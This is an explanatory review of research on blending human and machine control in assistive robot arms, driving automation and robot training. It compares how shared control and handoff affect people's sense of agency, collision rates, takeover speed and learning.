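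Intentional binding gives some support to these ratings. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012), people had to avoid a collision in a flight simulator while a computer took over more and more of the steps, from choosing a heading to carrying it out. With more automation, people reported having less control and judged the delay between the action and its effect to be longer, which indicates weaker binding. However, the study divided the steps between the person and the computer rather than blending their control.

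*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes an experiment closer to blending, in which a computer helped people move a mouse pointer to a target. Binding persisted with mild help but was significantly weaker with medium and high levels. People noticed the help at every level, so noticing it wasn't enough by itself to weaken binding.

### Help that preserved or raised agency

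The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*. In each of two experiments, 30 people used a joystick to keep a cursor at the center of a bar that moved unpredictably from side to side. The computer removed a fixed percentage of their error. Removing 90% of the error is the same as blending the person's position with the correct one at α = 0.9.

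At a weight of α = 0.33, people felt significantly more in control than they did without help. At weights from 0.66 to 0.9, their ratings didn't differ significantly from those without help. They felt less in control only at 0.95 and 1. When the computer made their errors 66% larger instead, they also felt less in control, so people weren't rating every change to the cursor as their own.

Ueda's participants were not told about the assistance, but that can't fully explain the result. Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) in which assistance raised people's sense of agency even though they knew about it.

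In *The Sense of Agency, Sense of Body Ownership*, Takechi, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) had 20 people control a real robot arm by moving their own hand, which carried a tracker. Their task was to pick up one of several balls arranged around the arm. The median agency score was slightly higher when the person supplied 75% of the movement (α = 0.25) than when they supplied all of it. The researchers didn't report a significant difference between the two, so the result suggests that a little help didn't reduce agency, but not that it increased agency. Agency was significantly lower when the person supplied half of the movement (α = 0.5) than when they supplied 75%.

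In *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction* (Endo, Fröhner and colleagues, 2020), 22 participants pushed a handle toward one of three targets. A motor gave the handle a short push toward the right target, a push toward a wrong one, or no push. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average sense of agency was 0.76 without a push, 0.68 with a correct push and 0.56 with a wrong one.

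Endo and colleagues emphasize that people felt more agency with correct help than with wrong help, although they supplied slightly less of the effective force themselves (77% compared with 80%). The difference in agency narrowly missed statistical significance, and correct help didn't score higher than no help. In the binding results, people underestimated the delay most with correct help, by 78 milliseconds on average, compared with 56 without a push and 47 with a wrong one, but the overall effect of the push wasn't significant. The study is better evidence that wrong help harms agency than that correct help improves it.

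### Why the experiments disagree

The feeling of control depends partly on whether the help follows the person's intention. Takechi and colleagues tested this by making the robot head for the ball next to the one the person wanted. At weights (α) of 0.5 and above, agency was significantly lower than when both aimed for the same ball. At α = 0.25, the difference was not significant.

But a shared goal isn't enough to preserve the feeling of control. In Collier's study, the arm always headed for the correct object, and participants' sense of agency still fell. A person can reach a can by many routes, but the computer steered only toward the straight one. In Ueda's task, only one position was correct at any moment, so the help could only move the cursor where the person was trying to put it. An assistant with the same goal as the person may still take a different route, as some of Javdani's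 participants found with the robot.

The feeling of control also depends on how easily people can compare their commands with the result. Morita and Ueda used the same blending formula, yet agency fell with Morita's gripper but not with Ueda's cursor. Morita and colleagues note that their participants' hands were lined up with the gripper in three-dimensional space, so even a small gap between them was noticeable. Ueda's participants saw only the corrected cursor and had to judge from the joystick where it would have been without help. When the help was moderate, they could reasonably conclude that they were doing well on their own.

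Ueda and colleagues explain this with cue integration, the theory that people give more weight to more reliable evidence. People rely mainly on comparing their command with the outcome when they can see exactly how the two differ, and otherwise judge by the result. The dot experiment by Wen and colleagues fits this, because hidden help raised the sense of agency only when a delay made it hard to match key presses to movements. Ueda and colleagues suggest that someone steering a slow-responding tanker might still feel in control with more than 90% automation.

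This makes it unlikely that one limit on the weight would suit every system. Agency had fallen noticeably by α = 0.5 with Takechi's arm, but with Ueda's cursor it didn't fall noticeably until α = 0.95. The right limit for the woman's wheelchair arm would depend on how quickly it responds, how closely it follows her usual route and how well she can see what it's doing.

### Agency when the machine acts separately

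Arrangements other than blending also affect agency. In the experiments by Le and colleagues, people had to stop a growing circle before it turned red. They worked either alone or with "Bobby", a computer program that could stop the circle for them. Whichever acted first stopped the circle, so the two never blended their actions. The analysis covered 123 people in one online experiment and 102 in another.

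On a scale from 1 to 100, people rated their control at 69 when alone and 63 with Bobby in the first experiment, and at 72 and 62 in the second. The researchers left out trials in which the participant hadn't acted, so people felt less control with Bobby even over circles that they had stopped themselves. Ratings hardly changed when Bobby only watched, so the drop apparently came from the possibility that someone else might act.

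Intentional binding changed in the opposite direction from the ratings. In the first experiment, people's estimates of the delay averaged 98% of its true length when they were alone and 91% when Bobby could act. In the second, the averages were 89% and 84%. If shorter estimates mean more agency, working with Bobby raised agency as measured by binding and lowered it as measured by ratings. Le and colleagues think ratings reflect a conscious judgment about responsibility, while binding reflects how strongly people link an action to its effect. The evidence for the change in binding was fairly weak, but the results are a reason not to treat the two measures as interchangeable.

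Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots. One acted by itself, one learned tasks from the user's demonstrations, one was controlled remotely by a professional operator, and one was controlled remotely by the user.

The robot that people controlled themselves got the highest agency ratings. On a five-point scale, the estimated ratings were about 0.9 points lower for the robot that learned from its user, 1.9 points lower for the fully autonomous robot and 2.0 points lower for the professionally operated robot. Yang and colleagues conclude that involving a third party, such as an operator or the manufacturer who programs the robot, reduces agency more than autonomy does. People wanted more control when a task was riskier, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies.

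If this is right, a robot in act mode could preserve much of its owner's sense of agency without any blending, provided she had taught it what to do. But the survey described the robot that learned from its user as one she could take over with a controller if she didn't like what it was doing, and it mentioned no such option for the autonomous robot. Some of the difference may therefore come from the chance to take over. The respondents also hadn't lived with any of these robots.

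### Feeling in control without having it

The experiment by Takechi and colleagues shows how a robot arm can hide a person's loss of effective control. At α = 0.5, when the robot and the person wanted different balls, the arm picked up the robot's choice in every trial, so the person had no effective control over the outcome. The weight was the same when they wanted the same ball, and there's no reason to think the person could have changed the outcome then either. Yet people felt significantly more in control when they agreed with the robot, because it happened to be doing what they wanted.

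In Ueda's experiment, a joystick movement that would normally shift the cursor 10 centimeters shifted it only 1 when α = 0.9. People still rated their control about as highly as when the joystick worked normally. They would have noticed the difference if they had tried to move the cursor away from the target, but the task gave them no reason to.

Feelings of control can be an even poorer guide when the commands come from the brain. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) trained 15 healthy people to move a cursor left or right by imagining clenching one hand. A cap of electrodes recorded their brain activity, and a computer decoded the direction. In the first of two experiments, the decoder picked the correct direction about 77% of the time. After each trial, people said whether they had felt in control of the cursor.

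When the cursor followed the decoder without an added delay, people said they felt in control in 84% of trials. In some trials the researchers secretly reversed the cursor, so that a signal decoded as "left" moved it right. People then usually felt that they had lost control. But if the decoder had mostly read the wrong direction, the reversal moved the cursor in the correct direction, and people tended to feel in control.

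People's answers about whether they had controlled the cursor depended on how often it moved in the intended direction. Once Evans and colleagues accounted for this, the accuracy of the decoded signals explained less than a tenth of a percent of the remaining variation in answers. In another set of trials, the cursor moved at random, regardless of the brain signals. People still said they had controlled it 39% of the time on average, although this varied a lot from person to person. They were more likely to say so when the cursor happened to move in the intended direction.

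A blended brain interface corrects poor signals, and its users may well experience the corrections as their own, which could make the device pleasant to use. But Evans's participants controlled a cursor without moving, so they had none of the sensations that normally tell people what their bodies are doing. A joystick user can feel which way she is pushing and is more likely to notice when the arm she is controlling goes a different way. People with the weakest or noisiest commands therefore need the most correction and may also be the least able to tell how much they're getting.

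Designers can strengthen people's sense of agency without changing how much control they have. Morita and colleagues played a tone whose pitch depended on a mixture of the hand's speed and the gripper's. At α = 0.5, students felt more in control with the tone than in silence, although the blend was the same. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022), people pressed a key to brake a moving circle. The researchers had told them that in most trials the circle would stop automatically, whatever they did. If the circle flashed when they pressed the key, they felt more responsible for stopping it, even in the automatic trials.

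Success can also make people feel, after the fact, that they had more control. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), people steered a dot to a target that changed color unpredictably. The target's color when the dot arrived determined whether the attempt succeeded, so successful and failed attempts involved almost the same steering. People still reported more control in the successful ones. A robot with blended control that succeeds more often could therefore get higher agency ratings for that reason alone.

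### Which claims survive

The methods used in this research limit the conclusions it can support. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, searched five databases and found only 22 suitable studies, most of which measured a broader sense of autonomy rather than agency. Of the three that measured agency with ratings, two relied on a single question. Few studies used the same questionnaire, and most of the experiments were short laboratory tasks. Glawe and colleagues considered the studies too different to combine in a statistical analysis. Their review also left out robots that can't work without human control, so it covers little of the research on blending. The experiments on blending share several of these problems, though, and Ueda and Morita each used only one question about control. Collier and colleagues also caution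 that disabled people may experience agency differently from their participants.

There is good evidence that people can feel less in control when the machine has a large share of control and they can see how the robot's movements differ from their commands. Studies have found this effect with a real robot arm, a virtual gripper and small robotic modules. There is also good evidence that the loss is greater when the machine pulls toward the wrong goal, and that a small amount of help toward the right goal need not cause any loss.

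The claim that blending preserves agency better than a handoff has much less support. None of these experiments compared a blend with a handoff that people had chosen and could reverse. Ueda's participants felt less in control at α = 1 than at 0.9, but they were using a disconnected joystick that they believed was connected. Someone who asks a robot to fetch her cup knows she has handed over control, and might feel satisfied that the cup arrived because she asked for it.

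High agency ratings aren't evidence of effective control either, unless the experiment gives people a reason to disagree with the machine. Researchers could test effective control by asking the woman to switch to the bowl when she is halfway to the cup. They could measure how hard and how long she has to push before the arm turns, and whether it reaches the bowl.

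## Direct comparisons of blending and handoff when one side errs

Supporters of blending say that it lets the person and the machine correct each other's mistakes. To compare it with handoff, researchers have to test both designs with the same automation, because otherwise better software could explain the difference. Most experiments with robot arms can't show whether blending corrects mistakes better than handoff because they compared blending with teleoperation or another kind of blending.

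Most tests that compare sharing with handoff come from driving, and even there they are rare. De Winter and colleagues cite only two articles that set out to compare the two, one of them a field test for the military, though they also discuss a few other experiments that tried both. By contrast, they cite a review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from automation and another of 189 studies on how to design takeover warnings. In the driving tests, the driver and the automation share control through a motor on the steering wheel (haptic shared control).

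### A silent failure before a curve

Supporters of shared control most often cite an experiment by Flemisch and colleagues (2008). As de Winter and colleagues describe it, the automation failed without warning just before a curve, leaving the driver to steer alone. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, while every driver who had been supervising the automation went off the road.

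After the failure, both groups had the same car and full control over it, so the difference must have come from what they had been doing beforehand. The drivers who shared control already had their hands on the wheel and were steering toward the curve, while the others had to notice that something was wrong before they could act.

This is strong evidence about one kind of error, in which the machine stops helping. A driver who shares control can then carry on as before. If the machine instead steers the wrong way, she has to overpower the motor that had been helping her.

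### One second to react

In *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested both kinds of error. Their 48 participants drove a simulated car at a constant 60 km/h. Occasionally a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle came in from the right and stopped in the middle of the lane, about 17 meters ahead. Drivers had about one second to avoid it, and the automation immediately steered left.

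The researchers divided the drivers into three groups of 16. In the handoff group, the steering wheel had no effect on the car while the automation was active, although the driver could still feel the motor turning it. The other two groups shared control with the motor. One group had weak guidance and the other had strong guidance, for which the motor was about three times as stiff. The researchers told all the drivers beforehand that the automation would always help them avoid obstacles.

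It did so for the first eight obstacles. In the last run, it failed. For half of each group the automation was idle, meaning that it did nothing when an obstacle appeared. For the other half it was adversarial, and steered into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle to avoid. These are the numbers of collisions:

| Automation | Handoff | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
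| Idle | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Adversarial | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

When the automation was correct, drivers crashed significantly less often with strong guidance than with weak guidance. Startled drivers tend to fight a wheel that suddenly turns by itself, and a weak motor gives way to them more easily. When the automation was adversarial, drivers with strong guidance crashed significantly more often. They reported recognizing the automation's mistake but finding it hard to overpower the motor in time.

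The handoff results for correct and adversarial automation follow from the design. The researchers had programmed the automation to avoid every obstacle when it worked, and the driver could not stop it when it swerved into traffic. The experiment therefore compared shared control with a handoff that the driver could not reverse. A driver who could take back control might have prevented some of the eight crashes, but might also have interfered when the automation was right.

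In the idle trials, the automation never switched on, so drivers in all three groups presumably had ordinary steering. Any real difference between the groups would have to come from what the drivers had learned to expect. Some drivers in the handoff group said they had relied on the automation and reacted late or not at all. But with eight drivers in each group, the difference in collisions wasn't statistically significant.

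Bhardwaj and colleagues also expected the handoff group to be slower to resume driving after a successful maneuver, but found no significant difference. This is some evidence against the idea that even a brief loss of control leaves drivers unprepared, although these drivers knew the handoff would last only a few seconds and had been told to keep their hands on the wheel.

### Collisions per 1,000 emergencies

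De Winter used these results to estimate collisions in 1,000 emergencies, assuming the automation was correct in 99% of them and adversarial in 1%. The estimates were 10 collisions with handoff, 55 with strong guidance and 228 with weak guidance.

Of 1,000 emergencies, the automation is correct in 990, so handoff causes 10 collisions, one each time the automation is wrong. With strong guidance, drivers crash in 6/128 of the 990 and 7/8 of the other 10, for a total of about 55 collisions (46.4 + 8.8). With weak guidance, they crash in 29/128 of the 990 and 3/8 of the other 10, for a total of about 228 (224.3 + 3.8). Most collisions under shared control therefore happen when the automation is right and the driver interferes.

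The same calculation gives these totals at other levels of reliability:

| Automation correct | Handoff | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 90% | 100 | 130 | 241 |
| 75% | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 70% | 300 | 295 | 271 |

De Winter correctly remarks that handoff would still cause the fewest crashes if the automation were only 75% reliable, but a slightly lower reliability changes the result. Weak guidance causes fewer crashes than handoff when reliability falls below about 73.4%, and strong guidance does so below about 72.7%. At 70%, the ranking is completely reversed.

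These thresholds are imprecise because each depends on what eight people did in the adversarial trials. If one more driver with strong guidance had avoided the collision, strong guidance would have overtaken handoff at a reliability of about 84%. If the one driver who did avoid it had crashed, strong guidance would never have overtaken handoff.

The type of failure matters too. If the automation is idle when it fails, strong guidance overtakes handoff at about 84% and weak guidance does so at about 69%. These figures are even less certain because the groups didn't differ significantly in the idle trials.

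A more basic problem is that the estimate assumes adversarial steering happens in 1% of emergencies, whereas in the experiment it happened when there was no emergency. The estimate should instead compare the number of false activations with the number of genuine emergencies. At these collision rates, handoff does best when there are fewer than about 36 false activations per 100 genuine emergencies.

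That standard may be harder to meet than it sounds, because a driver may go for years without needing an emergency swerve, while the automation could misfire on any trip. Even a system that misfires very rarely per kilometer could misfire more often than it is needed. But every false swerve in the experiment went toward oncoming traffic, and on a real road the other lane would often be empty. Without real figures on both points, the estimate can't show which design is safer overall. It does show that sharing control with the driver has a drawback when the machine is right, which is easy to overlook in a test that includes only machine failures.

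Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest making the motor stiff when the automation's confidence is high and weak when it is low. This would combine the low collision rates of both designs if the automation's confidence fell whenever it was wrong. But an automation that swerves to avoid a pedestrian who isn't there may have high confidence in that detection, and the driver would then have to steer against the motor at its stiffest.

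### Errors on both sides, with more time

*Who's the Boss?* reports a different result from an experiment that gave drivers about four seconds to avoid each obstacle. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested 11 people in a driving simulator, with ten obstacles in each run. The driver could not see two of the obstacles, the automation did not detect another two, and the other six were visible to both. The researchers told the drivers about these faults in advance.

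The drivers used three designs. With haptic shared control, the driver and the motor steered together. With "autopilot", the automation drove until the driver pressed a button to take over. With "active safety", the driver steered until the automation detected a likely collision and tried to take the wheel. Haptic shared control and autopilot used the same motor settings and planning software, which makes the comparison between them unusually clean.

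| Obstacles hit | Sharing | Autopilot | Active safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to both | 1 of 198 | 5 of 198 | 3 of 198 |
| Invisible to the driver | 3 of 66 | 4 of 66 | 19 of 66 |
| Undetected by the automation | 2 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| All obstacles | 1.8% | 3.0% | 6.7% |

Shared control had the lowest collision rate, but the overall differences between the designs weren't significant. The only clear result was that active safety did badly when the driver couldn't see the obstacle. Drivers often refused to let go of the wheel because they couldn't see anything the automation needed to avoid.

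Sharing control also had a small advantage over autopilot on other measurements. Drivers who shared control began moving away from the center of the road about 0.9 meters earlier, or less than a tenth of a second at their speed. They also took a slightly more direct path around the obstacle. Both differences were only just significant.

Either partner alone would have hit 20% of the obstacles. All three designs let the driver and the automation cover for each other, which prevented many of these collisions. But pairing them also created a few new errors. Together they hit nine obstacles that both could see, although neither ever hit a visible obstacle when driving alone.

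This experiment supports sharing more strongly than the emergency study does, perhaps because the drivers had more time to sense what the motor was doing and respond. The drivers knew that the automation would miss one obstacle in five. People watching for a fault every 20 seconds or so are unlikely to become as inattentive as a driver who hasn't seen one for months, so the test probably made autopilot look safer than it would be on a long trip. The test also included no adversarial steering, the kind of error that makes sharing hardest.

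### The case for sharing

Abbink and de Winter drew opposite conclusions from evidence like this in a 2022 debate published by de Winter and colleagues. Abbink argues that inattention, overreliance and loss of skill result from handing over control, and that designers can avoid them without giving up automation. Software that steers a car by itself can instead guide a driver through the steering wheel.

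Abbink says that as long as drivers are responsible for any failure, they should never have to rejoin a task they have left. With their hands on the wheel, they can feel what the automation is about to do, and over time they learn where it works badly. If they disagree with it, they can correct it without switching it off, and the correction gives the automation some information about what they want. Fast reflexes help them respond before they have worked out what went wrong.

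Abbink considers aviation, the usual example of successful handoff, a poor guide to driving. Airlines select their pilots and train them extensively. Pilots fly in pairs, follow strict procedures and usually have much more time to respond. Drivers have none of these advantages, and their surroundings are less predictable.

Abbink's argument is weakest where it moves from physical to mental engagement. Petermeijer, who replied to both sides, points out that there is little evidence that holding the wheel keeps people mentally engaged over long periods. A driver might follow the motor's movements while thinking about something else. Flemisch's drivers recovered after sharing control, but we can't infer from that what would happen after months of commuting with a motor that was nearly always right.

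De Winter adds that when the driver follows the automation's path closely, the forces can be too small to feel, so she may not know whether the automation is on. In the Flemisch experiment, the sensors also failed completely at the worst possible moment. Investigators study serious failures like this, and engineers can then fix the automation instead of making every driver share the steering permanently.

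### The case for handoff

De Winter mainly argues that drivers make too many mistakes to be kept in the loop without a good reason. If a machine steers better than a person, mixing in the person's commands makes the steering worse. In the emergency experiment, the clearest example, sharing control caused 35 collisions that the automation alone would have avoided.

Sharing control also gives only modest benefits over manual driving. De Winter cites a simulator study in which drivers on a narrow road averaged 7.4 cm from the center of their lane with haptic guidance and 8.7 cm without it. They also drove faster with the guidance, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7. The higher speed could easily cancel any safety gained from better steering. Machines are already better than people at staying in lane, so if precise steering is the goal, there is little reason to involve the driver.

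The driver and the automation may also pull the wheel in opposite directions, for example when the automation starts to overtake while the driver wants to stay in her lane. Better inference of the driver's goals would make these conflicts less common, but de Winter argues that no system can predict intentions perfectly. Drivers who find the conflicts annoying may turn the guidance off and lose its benefits.

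Abbink replies that emergency systems don't belong in the comparison. Automatic emergency braking acts only at the last moment, when a human would be too slow, so sharing control was never a realistic alternative. De Winter objects that this protects the claim by excluding the counterexample. For emergency steering, de Winter seems to have the better argument, because people can sometimes react in time: 12 of the 24 drivers avoided the obstacle without help in the idle trials.

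Petermeijer objects to a different part of the case for handoff, De Winter's point that human error causes most accidents. Under current law, the driver is responsible unless the car itself malfunctions, so nearly every accident counts as the driver's error. That statistic therefore can't establish how many accidents automation would prevent. Fewer accidents might not satisfy the public either, since people say in surveys they would accept self-driving cars only if they were considerably safer than human drivers.

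Abbink accepts that handoff is best once the automation is reliable enough for manufacturers to take responsibility while it is driving. The two sides disagree mostly about how close cars are to that point and what to do until then.

### Complexity and warning time

As a resolution, Petermeijer proposes choosing the design according to how complex the surroundings are. On a simple road, the automation can usually detect well in advance that it will need help. The driver then has time to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel, so handoff works well. In moderately complex traffic, the automation may fail with little warning, and a driver who is already steering can correct it sooner. In the most complex traffic, even shared control may do more harm than good, and the driver should steer alone.

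This fits the silent failure, in which the drivers had no warning, better than it fits the emergency experiment. Drivers in the emergency experiment had only about a second, which should favor sharing, but handoff did best whenever the automation was correct. Warning time matters only if the driver needs to intervene. If the automation is correct and the driver doesn't know what to do, bringing her in quickly makes things worse. The choice therefore depends on who is likely to be wrong as well as how much time there is.

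Petermeijer presents the relationship as a hypothesis, and it will shift as automation improves and more roads count as simple. For now, the automation often can't predict how much warning it can give in city driving, so Petermeijer recommends either sharing control or requiring drivers to keep their hands near the wheel.

Van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, tested whether sharing control also helps after a handoff. Thirty people played *Angry Birds* while a simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h. When a stationary vehicle appeared ahead, the car warned them to take over, giving them either five or seven seconds. With one design, they regained full control as soon as they intervened. With the other, the motor kept guiding them through the lane change. Each person did ten takeovers with each design, for a total of 600.

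When the motor kept helping, drivers followed a more consistent path, steered less sharply and moved out of the obstacle's way earlier. But they passed closer to the obstacle, and a likely reason is that the automation planned every lane change to take four seconds. With a five-second warning, drivers typically took about two seconds to react, so the planned lane change was still unfinished when they reached the obstacle. They steered against the motor significantly more in these cases than when they had seven seconds.

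Drivers hit the obstacle four times with the ordinary handoff and once when the motor kept helping. This difference is very weak evidence about the guidance, because all five collisions happened because drivers reacted too late, and the guidance began only after they intervened. Van Dintel replaced the five results with the same drivers' averages before comparing the designs. A software error also shortened 45 of the 150 seven-second warnings in the ordinary handoff to five seconds. Van Dintel analyzed these as urgent takeovers, but drivers still had less warning overall with the ordinary handoff.

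The drivers rated the two designs about equally useful and satisfying. In a test-track study that Petermeijer describes, drivers had a clearer preference for sharing. The automation steered a real car uncomfortably close to a parked one, using the same control algorithm for both designs. With handoff, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. With sharing, they steered farther away while the motor pulled against them. Petermeijer expects either experience to become annoying if it happens often. The study was still an unpublished manuscript when de Winter and colleagues cited it, and they give no figures.

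Here, the automation's path was slightly wrong and the driver needed to make only a small correction. Sharing control seems well suited to that, because she could move the car over without taking on the whole task and then let the motor continue steering. Surveys of car owners can show whether they still like this arrangement after using it for a while.

### Correcting a robot that is still learning

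People who train robots face a similar choice. A robot can learn a policy by imitating human demonstrations, but a small mistake may put it in a situation that none of the demonstrations covered, where it makes a bigger mistake. A person therefore watches the robot and corrects it, and the corrections become new training data. Usually the person takes full control to make a correction, which is called a gated intervention.

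*BlenDAgger* (September 2026) compares this with blended corrections. Both methods started from the same policy, and the same two experts, who were also the researchers, supplied the corrections. With the blended method, the policy kept working while they corrected it, and its weight followed this rule:

α = f(S) × f(C), where f(w) = 1/(1 + exp(−10 × (w − M − 0.5)))

S measures how closely the person's command agrees with the policy's, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. C is the policy's confidence, from 0 to 1, which is high when the situation resembles its training data. M is how hard the person is pushing, from 0 to 1. The controller calculates separate weights for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, so a person can take over the gripper's height while the policy keeps rotating it.

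Suppose the policy is fully confident and the person pushes in the same direction. If she pushes gently, with M at 0.1, the policy has almost all the control, with α at about 0.96. If she pushes at half strength, α falls to 0.25, and if she pushes as hard as she can, it is practically 0, even though she and the policy agree. A gentle push at right angles to the policy's movement also gives her nearly full control.

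Including the strength of the push solves a problem with rules that use only agreement, such as the one Zhou and colleagues tested. Under their rule, a push 30 degrees away from the policy's direction had almost no effect. When strength is included, a gentle push at that angle leaves α at about 0.92, but a push at 70% strength brings it below 0.01. The person can therefore make a small correction by pushing harder in the direction she wants.

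After five rounds of corrections, the robots tried the tasks alone. The robot trained on blended corrections scooped almonds into a bag in 50% of attempts, compared with 15% for the one trained on gated interventions. They put a can in a cupboard in 70% and 40% of attempts, respectively. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the blended method was ahead after every round on both tasks.

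Blending also succeeded more often than handoff on two of three simulated tasks, making coffee (27% against 19%) and using a microwave (12% against 5%). Both methods succeeded about 90% of the time on the third, a simple task of picking up an object and putting it away. The researchers conclude that blending helps mainly when a task has many steps.

Fourteen novices then corrected the robot with both methods. With blending, they finished successful attempts faster and spent less time intervening. In three of four comparisons, their blended corrections produced a better policy than their gated ones. On the almond task, the gated corrections reduced the policy's success rate to zero. Even with blending, the novices' corrections helped much less than the experts'.

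The study didn't detect a difference in workload between blending and handoff, but it didn't show that they were equally tiring either. The researchers used a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if the methods differed divided by the probability if they didn't. For workload it was 0.54, which they classify as inconclusive. For how smooth the robot felt, it was 0.26, which is evidence that the methods didn't differ. However, the recorded movements were 57% smoother with blending when people started and stopped correcting.

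This is good evidence that blending can make corrections faster and more useful for training, but not that people catch more mistakes with it. As far as the study could show, novices completed the tasks about as reliably with blending as with gated interventions, and there was no clear difference in how well they knew when to step in. The goal was also to produce a robot that works alone, so a high final success rate means the person is needed less.

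### How quickly a person can take over

Blending could be dangerous if it delays someone who urgently needs to stop the robot. *BlenDAgger* measures the time from when a person starts to intervene until the robot's movement is within 20% of the direction and speed she commands. In the simulated coffee task, the typical time was 0.15 seconds for gated interventions, 0.20 seconds for the adaptive rule above, and 1.15 seconds when α stayed at 0.5.

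Even the gated version transfers control with a short delay, because both it and the adaptive version smooth changes in α. Each update moves α halfway from its current value to the target. If α starts at 1 and the target is 0, it goes to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125.

The delay with a fixed half share is long for a different reason: the person has to wait until the policy commands roughly the movement she wants. An equal blend lies halfway between the two commands, so it can be within 20% of hers only if the policy's command is within about 40% of hers. If the policy's command never gets that close, she never regains control by this measure, however hard she pushes.

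Suppose the gripper on the woman's wheelchair is moving at 20 cm per second when she realizes it is about to knock over her cup. It would travel another 3 cm with handoff (0.15 seconds), 4 cm with adaptive blending (0.20 seconds) or 23 cm with a fixed half share (1.15 seconds). The extra centimeter with adaptive blending would rarely matter, but with a fixed half share the cup would probably be on the floor before she had control.

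The measurement doesn't include the time she needs to notice the problem. Drivers in Van Dintel's study took about two seconds to act after an explicit warning, which is 40 times the 0.05-second difference between gated and adaptive control. If blending kept her even slightly more alert, it could easily make up for that difference. But nobody has shown this for robot arms, and these are typical times from one simulated task. A safety designer would also want to know the longest delays, especially when the policy is confident and wrong.

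Of the adaptive rule's three signals, the policy's confidence reduces delay the most. Without it, the typical delay rose to 0.28 seconds, while removing either push strength or the measure of agreement left the delay at 0.20. Used alone, confidence gave a delay of 0.33 seconds, agreement 0.85 and push strength 1.02. The policy's confidence was probably often low when people chose to step in, so the policy gave way quickly. When a policy is confident and wrong, the controller must rely on the other two signals. A blended system that people may need to override urgently should therefore use those signals as well, or have a separate stop button.

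### What the robot should learn from a blended correction

When a person makes a gated intervention, the robot can simply learn to copy her commands. After a blended correction, it could learn either from her commands or from the movement it carried out, which its own commands partly determined.

In the coffee task, learning from the executed movement worked better. The policy's success rate was 8%, 15% and 27% over three rounds. When the researchers blended the commands in the same way but trained the policy only on the human part, the rates were 0%, 5% and 23%. The final gap is about as large as the variation between repeated training runs, so the main advantage may be faster learning at the start.

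This is probably because people adjust their commands to compensate for the machine's. Suppose the policy is moving the gripper 10 mm to the right at each step and the woman wants it to go straight ahead. With α at 0.5, she has to command 10 mm to the left to cancel this. If the robot learned from her command, it would later veer left in the same situation, whereas it would go straight if it learned from the executed movement.

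The experts' and novices' blended corrections were also 14% more similar to the robot's existing training data than their gated ones, and the novices led the robot into very unfamiliar situations less often when blending. This may make the new examples easier to learn from, particularly when the person is clumsy with the controls.

The gain in learning doesn't seem to depend on giving the person quick control. With a fixed half share of control, the policy reached a 15% success rate after three rounds, versus 5% with gated interventions, although people took far longer to get the robot to do what they wanted. A designer looking only at the trained policy's success rate could therefore choose a rule that is poor at letting people stop a mistake.

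A policy trained on executed movements can be trained on part of its own error, labeled as a human correction. If the woman in the example above had wanted the gripper to go left but had pushed only hard enough to make it go straight, the robot would have recorded straight ahead as the correct movement. Storing her command alongside the executed one would at least let researchers find the cases where the two were far apart and ask her which she had meant.

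## Evidence from cars and assistive robots in everyday use

Most experiments on blending last an hour or two, too short to show what people do once they're used to a machine. Cars provide longer tests. Many new cars have lane centering, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane, and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead. Together these are called partial automation, because the driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

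### Lane centering that stays on or switches off

Suppose a driver about to pass a truck wants to move slightly left within her lane. In a Ford with BlueCruise or a Nissan with ProPILOT Assist, she can turn the wheel a little and lane centering stays on. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, calls this cooperative steering. In a Tesla with Autopilot, the same movement switches lane centering off, and she has to turn it on again. Super Cruise, in General Motors cars, also stops steering. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), it can resume by itself, but only after she has returned to the center of the lane and stopped steering.

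Cooperative steering is thus a form of haptic shared control, while the Tesla and GM systems use a handoff. However, "cooperative" only means that lane centering stays on while the driver steers. Some cooperative systems resist so strongly that drivers complain about the car fighting them. Others resist at first but quickly give way as the driver keeps turning. The arbitration weight during a correction can therefore differ a lot between cooperative cars.

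In *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020), IIHS recommended shared steering, with the wheel applying little force near the center of the lane and more as the car drifts toward the edge of the road or an occupied lane. Few systems worked that way at the time. In IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* ratings, which use a test from March 2024, 11 of 14 systems got the top mark for cooperative steering. Nine of those 11 still got the lowest overall rating because of other weaknesses, often in driver monitoring.

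### What owners said they would do

*Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used one of these four systems, about 315 for each. The owners watched three videos filmed from a car like their own with the automation on. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car passed a pickup towing a trailer right next to the lane line. In the third, the pickup weaved in and out of its lane before the car passed it.

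With the steady pickup, owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than the others to say they would have no hands on the wheel (95% confidence interval 9% to 61%). With the weaving pickup, they were 48% less likely (22% to 67%). Both intervals were wide. On the clear road there was almost no difference.

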